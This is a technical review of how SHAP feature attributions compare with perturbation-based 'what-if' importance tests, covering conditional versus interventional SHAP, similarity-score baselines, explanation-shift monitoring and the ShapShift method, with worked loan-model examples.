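The average is 1.7336 / 2.02 = 0.858, but the paper gives 0.863. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even the paper's rounded products give 0.861. The error doesn't matter if it affects only the illustration. With the correct average, this feature's difference from the unaltered score is 0.96 − 0.858 = 0.102.

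Some algebra makes it easier to see what the importance measures. The sum of the weights is the same for every feature, so it cancels in the last step, and I_j is proportional to

|Σ w(p) [m(1) − m_j(p)]|.

This is the weighted sum of the losses in accuracy, and extreme alterations add little to it. In the example, multiplying by 0.01 and by 1.99 causes the two largest losses, 0.46 and 0.60, but together they contribute only about 5% of the sum. Gains and losses can cancel, because the formula takes the absolute value only after summing. If halving a feature raised accuracy by two points and multiplying it by 1.5 lowered accuracy by two points, the feature would have an importance of 0.

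Dividing each loss by the total removes the overall size of the losses. A model that loses ten points of accuracy on one feature and two on another gets the same importance values, 0.83 and 0.17, as a model that loses one point and 0.2 points. The score therefore measures how a model's losses divide among its features and can't be used to distinguish a fragile model from a robust one.

A measure based on accuracy also ignores the direction of the predictions. In the loan study, it would show the logistic regression's swing from 0 to 0.988 as two similar losses of accuracy, because putting nearly all the loans in either class is right about half the time. It would not separately show the sign reversals that worried Kridel and colleagues.

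### The follow-up: categorical features and similarity scores

For yes-or-no features, the text and the appendix pseudocode describe different procedures. In the text, p multiplies the number of rows in which the feature is on, so p = 2 doubles it and p = 1 leaves it unchanged. The pseudocode matches this for values below 1 if it is read as switching off a fraction 1 − p of the active rows. But for values of 1 and above, it uses the factor 2 − p where the text would require p − 1. On the same reading, p = 1 would double the number of active rows, and p close to 2 would change almost nothing.

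The mismatch may be only a misprint. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they gave the most heavily altered data the largest weight, and the importance of every categorical feature is wrong. This affects only the two datasets with categorical features, census records and card fraud. The same appendix appears in Dineen and colleagues' proceedings version.

Another difference from the loan study is that Dineen and colleagues treat every category as a separate yes-or-no column and describe no step that switches the old category off. If they left that step out, an altered census row could belong to two mutually exclusive categories.

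For the static side, they took the absolute SHAP value of each feature for the correct class and divided it by the total over all features. Each model then had two lists of numbers, which they compared using two measures of similarity.

Cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors and measures the angle between them. For lists without negative numbers, it runs from 0, when no feature has a nonzero importance in both, to 1, when the lists are proportional. It can be high even when the rankings differ. Suppose three features have static importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two values are swapped in the dynamic case. The cosine similarity is then 0.37 / 0.46 = 0.80.

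Jaccard similarity compares only the top k features from each list. It is the number of features in both top k sets divided by the number in at least one. In the paper's example, the static top two are petal length and petal width, and the dynamic top two are petal width and sepal length. Only petal width, one of the three features, is in both sets, so the score is 1/3. Dineen and colleagues included this measure because lenders who give customers reasons for a refusal often need only the top few features.

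### The follow-up: results by dataset and model

The main experiment used small, well-known datasets that most models can classify well: 150 iris flowers with 4 measurements, 177 wines with 13, 568 breast cancer cases with 30, and census records of 48,842 people with 14 features. The first three datasets have only continuous features. Dineen and colleagues trained five kinds of model, adding k-nearest neighbors, which classifies a case by the most similar training cases. They excluded a sixth, the support vector machine, because its SHAP values took too long to compute.

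The table shows the cosine similarities with accuracy as the performance metric. The last column is the mean of each dataset's 20 scores, one for each combination of five models and four metrics (accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall).

| Dataset | Neural network | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbors | Gradient boosting | Mean, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
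| Iris | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Wine | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Census | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Agreement falls as the number of features rises, except that the census data have fewer original features than the cancer data. The census categories are converted into many separate yes-or-no columns, and Dineen and colleagues attribute the low census scores to this, since each column receives a smaller share of the importance. The explanation is plausible, but the census data differ from the other three datasets in several ways. They are the only data in the table with categorical features, for which the procedure itself is in doubt. Gradient boosting also scored only 0.50 on the cancer data, which have no categorical features.

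Dineen and colleagues say that logistic regression had the highest average similarity and the lowest variance. Their scores fit the claim about variance but not the one about average similarity. Over all four datasets and all four metrics, nearest neighbors averages 0.87, logistic regression 0.84, the random forest 0.80, gradient boosting 0.79 and the neural network 0.77.

The choice of metric usually made little difference, but it made a very large one in the census data. Nearest neighbors scored 0.90 with accuracy and 0.26 with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Logistic regression scored 0.80 with accuracy and 0.55 with precision. The static explanation of the nearest-neighbors model therefore seems to hold up very well if judged only by accuracy, but poorly if judged by precision, which matters to anyone concerned about false alarms.

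For the neural network on the iris data, the cosine similarity is 0.83 despite large differences in the importance of individual features. Petal length was important according to SHAP, but altering it had no effect on the model's accuracy. Sepal length, whose SHAP importance was negligible, took over most of petal length's importance. Dineen and colleagues describe such shifts as recurring in the other datasets too, and as a reason to question how far the explanations can be trusted.

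### The follow-up: sample size, rankings and fraud

To find out whether more data bring the two kinds of importance closer together, Dineen and colleagues repeated the procedure for the neural network on census samples of different sizes:

| Rows | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The similarity falls at first and then rises. A straight line through the six points explains 58% of the variation, and Dineen and colleagues rightly decline to claim that larger samples make explanations agree. They report only one score per size, so we can't tell how much of the pattern would appear again in a second run. The scores may be unstable. In the main experiment, the similarity was 0.51 for the same kind of model, census data and metric, compared with 0.87 here with 32,000 rows. This gap is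 almost as large as the whole range in the table, and the paper does not explain it.

The Jaccard scores, which compare the top ten features from each list, look better. Dineen and colleagues left out the iris data, which have only four features, and every model on the remaining datasets scored above 0.5, with a mean of 0.84. They acknowledge that a large k inflates the score. The inflation is extreme for the wine data, which have 13 features. Any two selections of ten must share at least seven, so no wine model could have scored below 7/13, or about 0.54, however badly its rankings disagreed. The result means more for the cancer data, where two selections of ten out of 30 features need not overlap at all.

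Finally, they tried the method on fraud data from J.P. Morgan, a synthetic dataset modeled on real transactions. In the full dataset, 98% of the transactions were genuine, so they removed most of these until fraud made up half of the remaining 3,430. None of the models did well on this task:

| Model | Accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.90 |
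| Random forest | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.66 | 0.97 |

Dineen and colleagues attribute the neural network's low similarity to the small number of fraud cases it learned from. That cannot be the whole explanation, because nearest neighbors learned from the same cases, had the same accuracy and scored 0.99. They also mention that the transaction amount alone supplied more than half of the predictive power. When one feature dominates both lists, the cosine similarity is high almost regardless of the other features, so the scores between 0.88 and 0.99 may largely reflect the importance of the amount.

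### Discontinuity or agreement

Dineen and colleagues conclude that static and dynamic explanations show a "moderate to high level of consensus", and that in datasets with few features even extreme alterations do not drastically change the features' importance or general order. They see the results as further support for SHAP. Three years earlier, the same researchers had reported a discontinuity and doubted that such explanations were ready for uses like telling applicants why a bank refused them credit.

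The second result does not overturn the first. The follow-up contains no Lending Club loans, so nobody has calculated a similarity score for the models in which the mismatches appeared. The new score can also miss such mismatches. In the random forest, the last payment ranked second in SHAP but had almost no effect when altered, and a cosine similarity of 0.9 is possible even with a feature like that. The remark about extreme alterations is also weak, because the weights nearly remove them from the calculation.

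Much of the contrast comes from what each paper emphasizes. Kridel and colleagues found that most features behaved as expected, but their conclusion focuses on the exceptions. Dineen and colleagues reported the average in their conclusion, although scores ranged from 0.26 to 1.00. A lender with a model like theirs would learn more from the individual scores, because a mean of 0.82 across four datasets is little help in telling whether its own model is one that scores 0.99 or 0.50.

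In the published conclusion, Dineen and colleagues also cite the agreement as a first sign that explanations hold up in production. Their anonymous review draft has the same scores for the datasets and models, but in it they only raised the question. They added the claim without any new experiment on data that had drifted.

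## Does disagreement show that an explanation fails in deployment?

Kridel and colleagues took the mismatches between SHAP and their what-if results as a reason to doubt explanations in real use. Dineen and colleagues likewise thought the low agreement on the census data "would be alarming in a deployed setting", and they took the high agreement on other datasets as a reason to trust explanations.

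Both inferences need four assumptions:

- Multiplying one feature by a constant imitates what happens to data in deployment.
- SHAP importance and the perturbation score measure the same property of a model.
- A correct attribution matches the model's behavior on inputs unlike the data.
- The similarity scores can tell real agreement from the agreement of two unrelated lists.

The first three are false in general, and the last is true only for some of the datasets.

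### Scaling one feature creates impossible loans

The loan data contain both the interest rate and the monthly installment, and when market rates rise, installments rise too. A three-year loan of $10,000 has an installment of $332 at 12% and $344 at 14.4%. The what-if test raises the rate by a fifth but leaves the installment at $332, so the altered row describes a loan whose installment is too low for its rate.

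Shifting one feature at a time can make a model look far more sensitive than it would be in use. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, and a linear model gives one a weight of 10 and the other a weight of −9. A real shift of one unit in both moves the score by 1. Shifting only the first feature by one unit moves the score by 10, which is correct for the formula but ten times the change the lender would see.

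Nonlinear models have a further problem, extrapolation, which Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. A flexible model learns only where it has data, and elsewhere its output depends on the type of model. In their example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

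In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the last four had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above the other three features of equal weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The linear regression kept the correct order. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

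A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁, so the training cases lay along a diagonal. A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training cases in the same region, or leaf. In an empty corner, where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, a leaf contains only cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. Some trees therefore predict a high value there and others a low one, so the forest seems to respond to x₂. Neural networks fail differently. When 100 networks were trained on such data, their predictions disagreed more at points farther from the diagonal.

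Unlike permutation, multiplication can give a loan an interest rate that no loan in the data had. For example, a factor of 1.8 turns a rate of 25% into 45%. The weights used by Dineen and colleagues make this less likely by favoring factors close to 1, but they don't adjust the loan's other features to match its new rate.

SHAP is not a reliable standard of comparison here either, because, as Borgonovo and colleagues point out, it also runs the model on spliced inputs and has the same extrapolation problem. A low similarity score may mean that the two methods evaluated the model in different regions that contain no data.

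Borgonovo and colleagues propose a fix for permutation that could also be used in a what-if test. They predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction leaves unexplained. In an example with two features and a correlation of 0.95, this still put some points outside the range of the data. Converting each feature to a normal distribution before the shuffle and back again after it kept the new points among the original ones. Their proof that the new data follow the original distribution holds only if the features depend on each other in the way that normal variables do (a Gaussian copula). An analyst who applied the same idea to a rise in interest rates would also change the installment and the loan grade by the amounts that usually accompany such a rise. Neither of the two comparison studies did this.

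### An important feature that flips no decision

SHAP divides a prediction among the features, while the perturbation score measures lost accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses the cutoff between classes. The two results can differ completely, even for a simple model on realistic data.

Take a model that scores loans as 4 × interest rate (in per cent) + other debts (in thousands of dollars), and predicts that a loan will go bad if the score is 50 or more. Suppose it is right about all four of these loans:

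| Loan | Interest rate | Other debts | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2,000 | 42 | Good |
| 2 | 10% | $4,000 | 44 | Good |
| 3 | 15% | $10,000 | 70 | Bad |
| 4 | 15% | $36,000 | 96 | Bad |

With the same four loans as reference data, a feature's attribution for a loan is its points for that loan minus its average points across the loans. Debts contribute 13 points on average, and the loans differ from that by an average of 11.5 points. The interest rate contributes 50 points on average, and each loan differs from that by 10. Debts are therefore more important according to SHAP, with 53% of the total.

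Multiplying everyone's debts by any factor between 0 and 2 changes all four scores. But loan 2 stays below 48, and loans 3 and 4 stay above 60, so no prediction flips and the accuracy remains 100%. Debts therefore get a perturbation importance of 0. Scaling the interest rate does flip predictions, so the rate gets an importance of 1. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.66, although both methods describe the model correctly.

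Something similar may have happened in the iris data, where petal length was important to the neural network according to SHAP, but altering it did not reduce the network's accuracy. The published scores are not enough to confirm this, because they don't include the changes in the model's probabilities.

Multiplying a feature also differs from SHAP because the effect depends on how far the value is from zero, while the SHAP attribution depends on how far it is from the average. In a linear model, multiplying a feature x with weight w by p changes the output by w × (p − 1) × x, while the attribution is w × (x − mean). If the average credit score in a sample is 700, a borrower with that score gets an attribution of 0, but raising the score by 20%, to 840, changes the output by 140w. The effect of scaling can also depend on the units. Raising 10 °C by 20% gives 12 °C, but raising the same temperature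 by 20% in Fahrenheit, from 50 °F to 60 °F, gives almost 16 °C.

This may explain why sepal length took over most of petal length's importance in the iris network. Sepal length in those data averages about 5.8 cm with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, while petal length averages about 3.8 cm with a standard deviation of 1.8 cm. If the features kept their original units, scaling changed sepal length by more centimeters than any other feature, even though it varies relatively little between flowers.

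Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared changes in attributions with changes in decisions. He trained a random forest on the census data, froze it, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. He explained the predictions for 120 people, using three, five or ten bands. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of them, but 45% to 94% had a large change in a SHAP attribution with no change of class. A change counted as large if it was larger than 95% of the changes that came from rerunning SHAP with a different random seed.

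Patel shows that the procedure is mathematically the same as explaining the original model for a person of the altered age, with the ages in the reference data altered too. The attributions changed because the inputs did, so instability alone does not explain the change. Counting flipped decisions would have missed nearly all of this change. The order of the features within each explanation hardly changed, so the result concerns the size of attributions more than their ranking.

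### True to the model or true to the data

Even if a what-if test measured the right quantity, we would still need a reason why attributions should match a model's behavior on inputs that do not occur. Researchers disagree about whether they should, and the dispute is over whether to use interventional (or marginal) SHAP or conditional SHAP, which respects the correlations between features.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version on the grounds that an explanation should treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output. They distinguish a borrower's real interest rate from the number entered in the model's interest-rate field. Real rates and incomes may influence each other or share a common cause, but changing the number in one field doesn't change the others. A method that studies the effect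 of that field should therefore not adjust the others to fit. An analyst can apply this rule without a theory of how rates and incomes are related.

Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose two features always equal each other and are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Under the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because it reveals x₁. Learning x₂ second adds nothing. The attribution for x₂ is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, the same as for x₁, although the model never uses x₂. The interventional version gives x₂ zero and x₁ the full ½.

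For this reason, Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional expectations more accurately. In their view, the usual approximation, which ignores the correlations, is what SHAP should compute.

They also compared the two versions in experiments with linear models. In one, they repeatedly drew four features from smartphone motion data, fitted a linear model that predicted the fourth from the other three, and calculated both kinds of Shapley value. The interventional values came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is the interventional attribution for a linear model. The experiment shows how far the conditional values can be from that standard, but not that the standard is right.

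The conditional version is harder to estimate in practice because hardly any past borrowers match a new one exactly on several continuous features. A method therefore has to estimate what similar borrowers would look like. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* finds that conditional attributions are highly sensitive to such sparse data.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) base their case for the conditional version on the problem of extrapolation. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, they use "data manifold" to mean the small part of the space of possible inputs to which correlated features confine real cases. Nobody has trained or tested the model outside it, so an explanation that averages the model's outputs there may describe accidental behaviour.

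Any number of formulas can also agree on all real cases and differ elsewhere. In the example above, the model g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ makes the same predictions as f on every real case. The interventional version attributes f's predictions entirely to x₁ and g's entirely to x₂, while the conditional version gives the same explanation for both.

A lender could exploit this to hide discrimination. If other features reveal a borrower's sex, a model can infer it from them without using the sex field. Frye and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with a neural network that predicted incomes from census data. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional importance of sex fell to zero. The conditional explanations of the two networks were similar.

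Frye and colleagues also tested whether explanations could identify a known cause. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value. In 1% of the cases, the first five features were instead readings of the opposite value, which made these cases outliers. An outlier detector found all of them. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions. The interventional version was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

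The interventional errors arose because splicing together features from different cases broke the correlations that the detector had learned. The method therefore created new outliers when it was used to explain an existing one. The result is little help to someone who wants to know why a particular case is unusual, though a defender of the interventional version could reply that the detector does respond to those mixtures.

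**The two versions disagree partly because they answer different questions.** Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". Their loan experiment supported one version and their gene experiment supported the other, but they consider the interventional version the better choice for most uses of explainable AI.

In their example from health data, they predicted deaths within five years for 25,535 people, using a linear model with age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body mass index (BMI), but when they included BMI in the explanation, the conditional version shifted some of the importance from the other features to BMI. This is wrong as an account of what the model computes, but the same property could alert an auditor to a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature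 that its developers had excluded.

Other papers propose intermediate approaches. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that the interventional version leaves out indirect effects, such as a better loan grade reducing the predicted risk by lowering the interest rate. Its attributions depend on why features are correlated, and they equal the interventional values if the correlation comes only from a common cause. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weights the model's output by how probable the input is, so that outputs for nearly impossible inputs count for little.

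The dispute is still open. More than six years after Janzing and colleagues called conditional Shapley values conceptually wrong, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as standard and leaves the other version aside.

Neither version is guaranteed to match the model's behavior on scaled data, and the conditional version cannot match it in general. The models f and g have identical conditional attributions, but halving x₁ changes the output of f and not g, so the attributions must disagree with the what-if test for at least one of the two models.

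The interventional version depends on how the model handles unusual combinations, but only of values that occur in the reference data. Suppose a model calls every loan above 40% interest bad, and no loan in the data charges more than 30%. The interventional attributions don't reflect this rule because none of the inputs they use triggers it, whereas multiplying the rates by 1.5 does. The mismatch would be useful to know about, but the attributions would still be correct for every borrower the lender has.

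Agreement can be just as uninformative. A what-if test that switched borrowers' sex and changed nothing else would probably find little effect in the network that Frye and colleagues altered. SHAP and the test would then agree that sex was unimportant, and a regulator who relied on their agreement would miss the hidden dependence.

### How similar unrelated importances look

Importance values are never negative, so two lists point in roughly the same direction even if they have nothing to do with each other. Dineen and colleagues don't report how similar unrelated lists would be, but this is easy to calculate. If two lists have many features and their values come independently from the same distribution, the cosine similarity is close to

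1 / (1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For an exponential distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, c is 1 and the similarity is 0.50. For a uniform distribution that starts at zero, c² is ⅓ and the similarity is 0.75. With fewer features, both levels are higher.

The table compares these calculated levels, which are not published results, with the average scores Dineen and colleagues reported over all models and metrics. The census figure assumes the categories became about 100 columns.

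| Dataset | Features | Unrelated lists, exponential | Unrelated lists, uniform | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Census | About 100 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The wine and iris scores are well above both levels, but a single iris score is weak evidence because the data have only four features. With so few features, scores for unrelated exponential lists have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so values above 0.9 are not rare. In the cancer data, the mean does not show the failure for gradient boosting, whose four scores all lie between 0.41 and 0.50, below the exponential level. In the census data, 8 of the 20 scores are 0.51 or lower, including all four for the neural network. Unrelated lists would be expected to have a "moderate" similarity of 0.5.

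Real importance values need not follow either distribution. If a few features dominate more strongly than in an exponential distribution, the chance level falls below 0.50, and a score of 0.5 may reflect some agreement. An analyst with the two lists can avoid guessing by shuffling one of them many times and recording the similarity each time. For lists a and b of m features that each add up to 1, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly

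1 / (m × ‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the earlier example with importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, swapping the first two gave a similarity of 0.80. That sounds high, but the average over all shuffles is already 0.72.

How much a Jaccard score tells us depends on the number of features. Every model scored above 0.5 for its top ten features. The wine data have only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists score at least 7/13, and random lists average 0.63. A score above 0.5 is therefore no evidence of agreement for wine. The cancer data have 30 features, and a score above 0.5 means that the two lists share at least seven of their top ten. Two random lists would do this only about once in 200 attempts, so the cancer result is good evidence that SHAP and the perturbation score pick many of the same features.

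### The question that a what-if test answers

Besides giving its reasons, a bank that refuses an applicant may have to suggest changes that would improve the applicant's chances next time, as Kridel and colleagues point out. Such a suggestion is a claim about what the model would do with a different input. The bank's models also need governance approval, and a reviewer may ask whether the predicted risk ever falls when it ought to rise.

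A what-if test addresses these questions directly, and SHAP does not. Loan 4 in the example has a score of 96, which is 33 points above the average, and SHAP attributes 23 of those points to debts. "Your debts" is a correct answer to the question of what sets this loan apart from the others. But a borrower who took that answer as advice and paid off all $36,000 of debt would be refused again, because the score would still be 60 and the model would still predict a bad loan.

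The objection that single-feature changes are artificial is also weaker in this setting. A borrower who pays off a credit card from savings lowers their debts and may change nothing else on the application, so the altered row describes an application the bank could receive next month. Changing the loan grade alone doesn't produce such an application, because the grade helps determine the interest rate.

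For the same reason, the sign reversals in the loan study are worth a lender's attention, whatever importance SHAP assigns to the interest rate. The finding needs no supporting similarity score, but the alterations must be realistic, because a reversal that appears only among loans that could not exist is no reason to reject a model.

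## Explaining a fixed model when the data shift

When a lender's applicants change, the lender can run its model on the new loans instead of inventing altered ones. The model's formula stays the same, but different parts of it may affect the decisions on the new loans. For example, a rule for interest rates above 20% hardly matters while few loans reach that level, but it can decide most refusals once many do.

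The lender may want to know whether the model's predictions now depend on different features. Or it may see that the average predicted risk has risen and want to know which change among its borrowers caused the rise. Researchers have developed separate methods for these two questions, and both can be used before anyone knows which of the new loans will default.

### Comparing two sets of attributions

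Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare how a model's predictions are explained on old and new data. Write S(f, x) for the list of attributions that model f gets for case x, and S(f, D) for all such lists in a dataset D. Explanation shift occurs if

S(f, D_new) ≁ S(f, D_train),

where ≁ means that the two collections come from different distributions.

Comparing the distributions of a feature's attributions is stricter than comparing its importance. Suppose the interest rate adds 2 points to the predicted risk for half of the old borrowers and subtracts 2 points for the other half, while it adds 2 points for every new borrower. The average absolute attribution is 2 in both datasets, so the importance is the same, but the distributions differ.

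Their detector works as follows:

1. Train the model on the training data.
2. Compute attributions for held-out cases from the same population. (The training cases themselves would be a poor standard, because the model may have overfitted them.)
3. Compute attributions for the new cases.
4. Label the held-out attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and pool them.
5. Train a second classifier on part of the pool to tell, from the attributions alone, which dataset a case came from.
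6. Test this classifier on the rest of the pool.

The test uses the second classifier's AUC, the probability that it gives a random new case a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so there is no sign of explanation shift. If this classifier is a logistic regression, its weights also show which features' attributions have changed.

### When an unused feature shifts

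Suppose the lender also records the hour at which each borrower applied, and the model gives the hour a weight of 0. Earlier borrowers applied at 1 p.m. on average. The lender then launches a phone app, and the average moves to 8 p.m., while interest rates, incomes and payments stay the same.

A monitor that compares the inputs raises an alarm because the distribution of hours has changed, but the attributions stay the same. The hour's attribution is 0 × (20 − 13) = 0 for the average new borrower and 0 for everyone else, and the other three features have the same attributions as before. The detector's AUC stays near 0.5, so the lender can ignore the alarm.

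The lender's model gives the interest rate a weight of 1.5. If market rates rise and the average interest rate goes from 12% to 17%, its average attribution rises from 0 to 1.5 × (17 − 12) = 7.5 points. The lender sees this rise only if it keeps the old reference data, because the average would be 0 again if measured against the new loans.

Mougan and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on simulated data, with 50,000 cases per dataset. The outcome was the product of two features plus noise, and a third feature had no effect. When they raised the third feature by 1 in the new data, a statistical test detected a change in the inputs but not in the predictions or attributions.

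The benefit depends on the model not using the feature at all. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used in this simulation gives the same result when both distributions are rescaled by the same factor. If the lender's model gave the hour a weight of 0.001, the attributions would be the hours on a smaller scale, and the test would detect the shift as easily as it does in the inputs. Yet the move from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. would change the average prediction by only 0.007 points. A lender should therefore check the size of a change in attributions as well as whether a test can detect it.

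### Changes that other monitors miss

Checking inputs one at a time can also miss a change that matters to the model. In another simulation by Mougan and colleagues, two features had a correlation of 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same, so the test on the inputs found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Testing the attributions did detect the change, with both p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

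This is an advantage over checking single inputs, but not over checking predictions. The outcome was again the product x₁x₂ plus noise. When the features in the reference data are uncorrelated and average 0, each feature's Shapley value is ½x₁x₂, half of the ideal model's prediction, so any change in these attributions also appears in the predictions.

In a third simulation, the attributions change but the distribution of predictions does not. The model is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ lies between 1 and 2. In the new data the features swap ranges, which leaves the distribution of their sum the same. But measured against the old means of 0.5 and 1.5, the average attributions move from 0 for both features to +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A bank using such a model would refuse as many applicants as before but give them different reasons.

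As long as the reference data stay fixed, the distribution of predictions cannot change unless the distribution of attributions changes too, because the Shapley values and the base value add up to the prediction.

### Tests on census data

The evidence from real data is less clear. Mougan and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data on white respondents, then applied them to data with a growing share of a racial group absent from the training data. The models did not use race as a feature. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the share of the new group, so a value of 1 means the reading rose in a straight line as the share grew.

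| What the monitor compares | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Order of feature importance | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The simplest input monitor did as well as the attributions, and the researchers call the difference statistically insignificant. The experiment therefore gives little support to their broader claim that explanation shift is the more sensitive indicator. It also lacks an independent measure of how much the model's behavior changed. A monitor scores well if it tracks the new group's share, whether or not that group affected the model's behavior.

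In a simulation where the correlation between two features grew step by step, the attributions scored best, at 0.99, but the distance between the predictions reached 0.97. The monitor that checked inputs one at a time failed completely, at 0.01. Based on both experiments, a lender that only wants an alarm could do almost as well by watching its predictions, which take much less computation than attributions.

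Attributions also show which features are involved. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on 2014 data from California and applied it to 2018 data from seven places. California itself had changed least, and Puerto Rico differed most, chiefly in the attributions for place of birth. For a model that predicted whether people commuted for more than 20 minutes, Kansas differed most. Comparing the populations alone can't explain such a difference between models, although the two models also had partly different features.

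The readings also depend on the model. In another census test, explanation shift appeared only in decision trees deeper than 2. Across combinations of model and detector, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63, so no fixed cutoff suits every case. A lender could find its own cutoff by running the detector on two samples of old loans.

The detector's AUC was practically the same with interventional and conditional SHAP values, but the comparison used only linear models. For these models, either kind of SHAP value can be a linear transformation of the inputs, which a linear detector can largely undo, so the result is only weak evidence about nonlinear models.

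### When only the outcomes change

SHAP values don't use the outcomes, so no method based on them can detect a change in P(Y|X) alone.

In the recession, the same kinds of borrowers default twice as often. If the lender scores 10,000 new loans and the average predicted risk is 11%, it expects 1,100 defaults, but 2,200 occur. The inputs, predictions and attributions all have the same distributions as in the old data, so the detector's AUC is 0.5 even though the model predicts only half as many defaults as occur.

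Mougan and colleagues show this for a linear regression and list it among their method's limitations. Monitoring inputs or predictions has the same limitation. A lender needs outcomes for at least a sample of new loans before it can conclude that its model is still accurate.

An alarm also does not prove that the model has lost accuracy. If market rates rise, the attributions shift, but the predictions remain accurate as long as the model is right about how borrowers with high rates behave.

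Once outcomes arrive, attributions can help locate the change. In one simulation, researchers changed the outcome from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂² and trained a second model on the new outcomes. The two models' predictions had the same distribution, but their attributions differed. By then a lender could simply measure the old model's errors. Comparing attributions would also show which features now relate differently to default, but it requires training another model.

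### Dividing up a change in the average prediction

A rise in the average predicted risk calls for a different kind of explanation. The lender wants to know, for example, that more of its borrowers now pay high rates, or that fewer of them have made large payments. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) use the Shapley formula to divide the change in the mean prediction among such changes in the population, instead of among features. They call the method ShapShift.

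The players come from the splits of a decision tree. Suppose the lender's model is a small tree. It predicts a risk of 5% for every loan with a rate of 15% or less. Above 15%, it predicts 30% for borrowers with small payments so far and 10% for the rest. The data change as follows:

| Proportion | Old loans | New loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rate above 15%, among all loans | 20% | 50% |
| Small payments, among loans above 15% | 50% | 75% |
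| Mean predicted risk | 8% | 15% |

To divide the rise of 7 points, ShapShift changes one proportion at a time and recalculates the mean:

- With only the share of high rates changed, the mean is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10) = 12.5.
- With only the share of small payments changed, it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10) = 9.

The share of high rates adds 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 points if it changes first and 15 − 9 = 6 points if it changes second, so its contribution is the average, 5.25 points. The share of small payments adds 1 point if it changes first and 2.5 if it changes second, so its contribution is 1.75 points. Together they account for all 7 points.

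The second proportion is conditional because it covers only loans above 15%. This lets the method change one proportion while holding the other fixed. The shares of loans in each leaf of the tree must add up to 1, so if the method used those instead, raising one would force it to lower others, which it could do in many ways. Bewley and colleagues give an example in which a leaf received a contribution of 0.017 even though its share stayed at 25%.

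Most lenders would use many trees or a neural network, so no single tree would determine the prediction. In these cases, ShapShift uses one tree and adds another player, the change in the model's mean prediction within each leaf. This player's contribution is the part of the shift that the tree's proportions don't explain. For an ensemble, ShapShift analyzes every tree and keeps the one with the smallest unexplained part. For other models, it fits a substitute tree designed to keep this part small.

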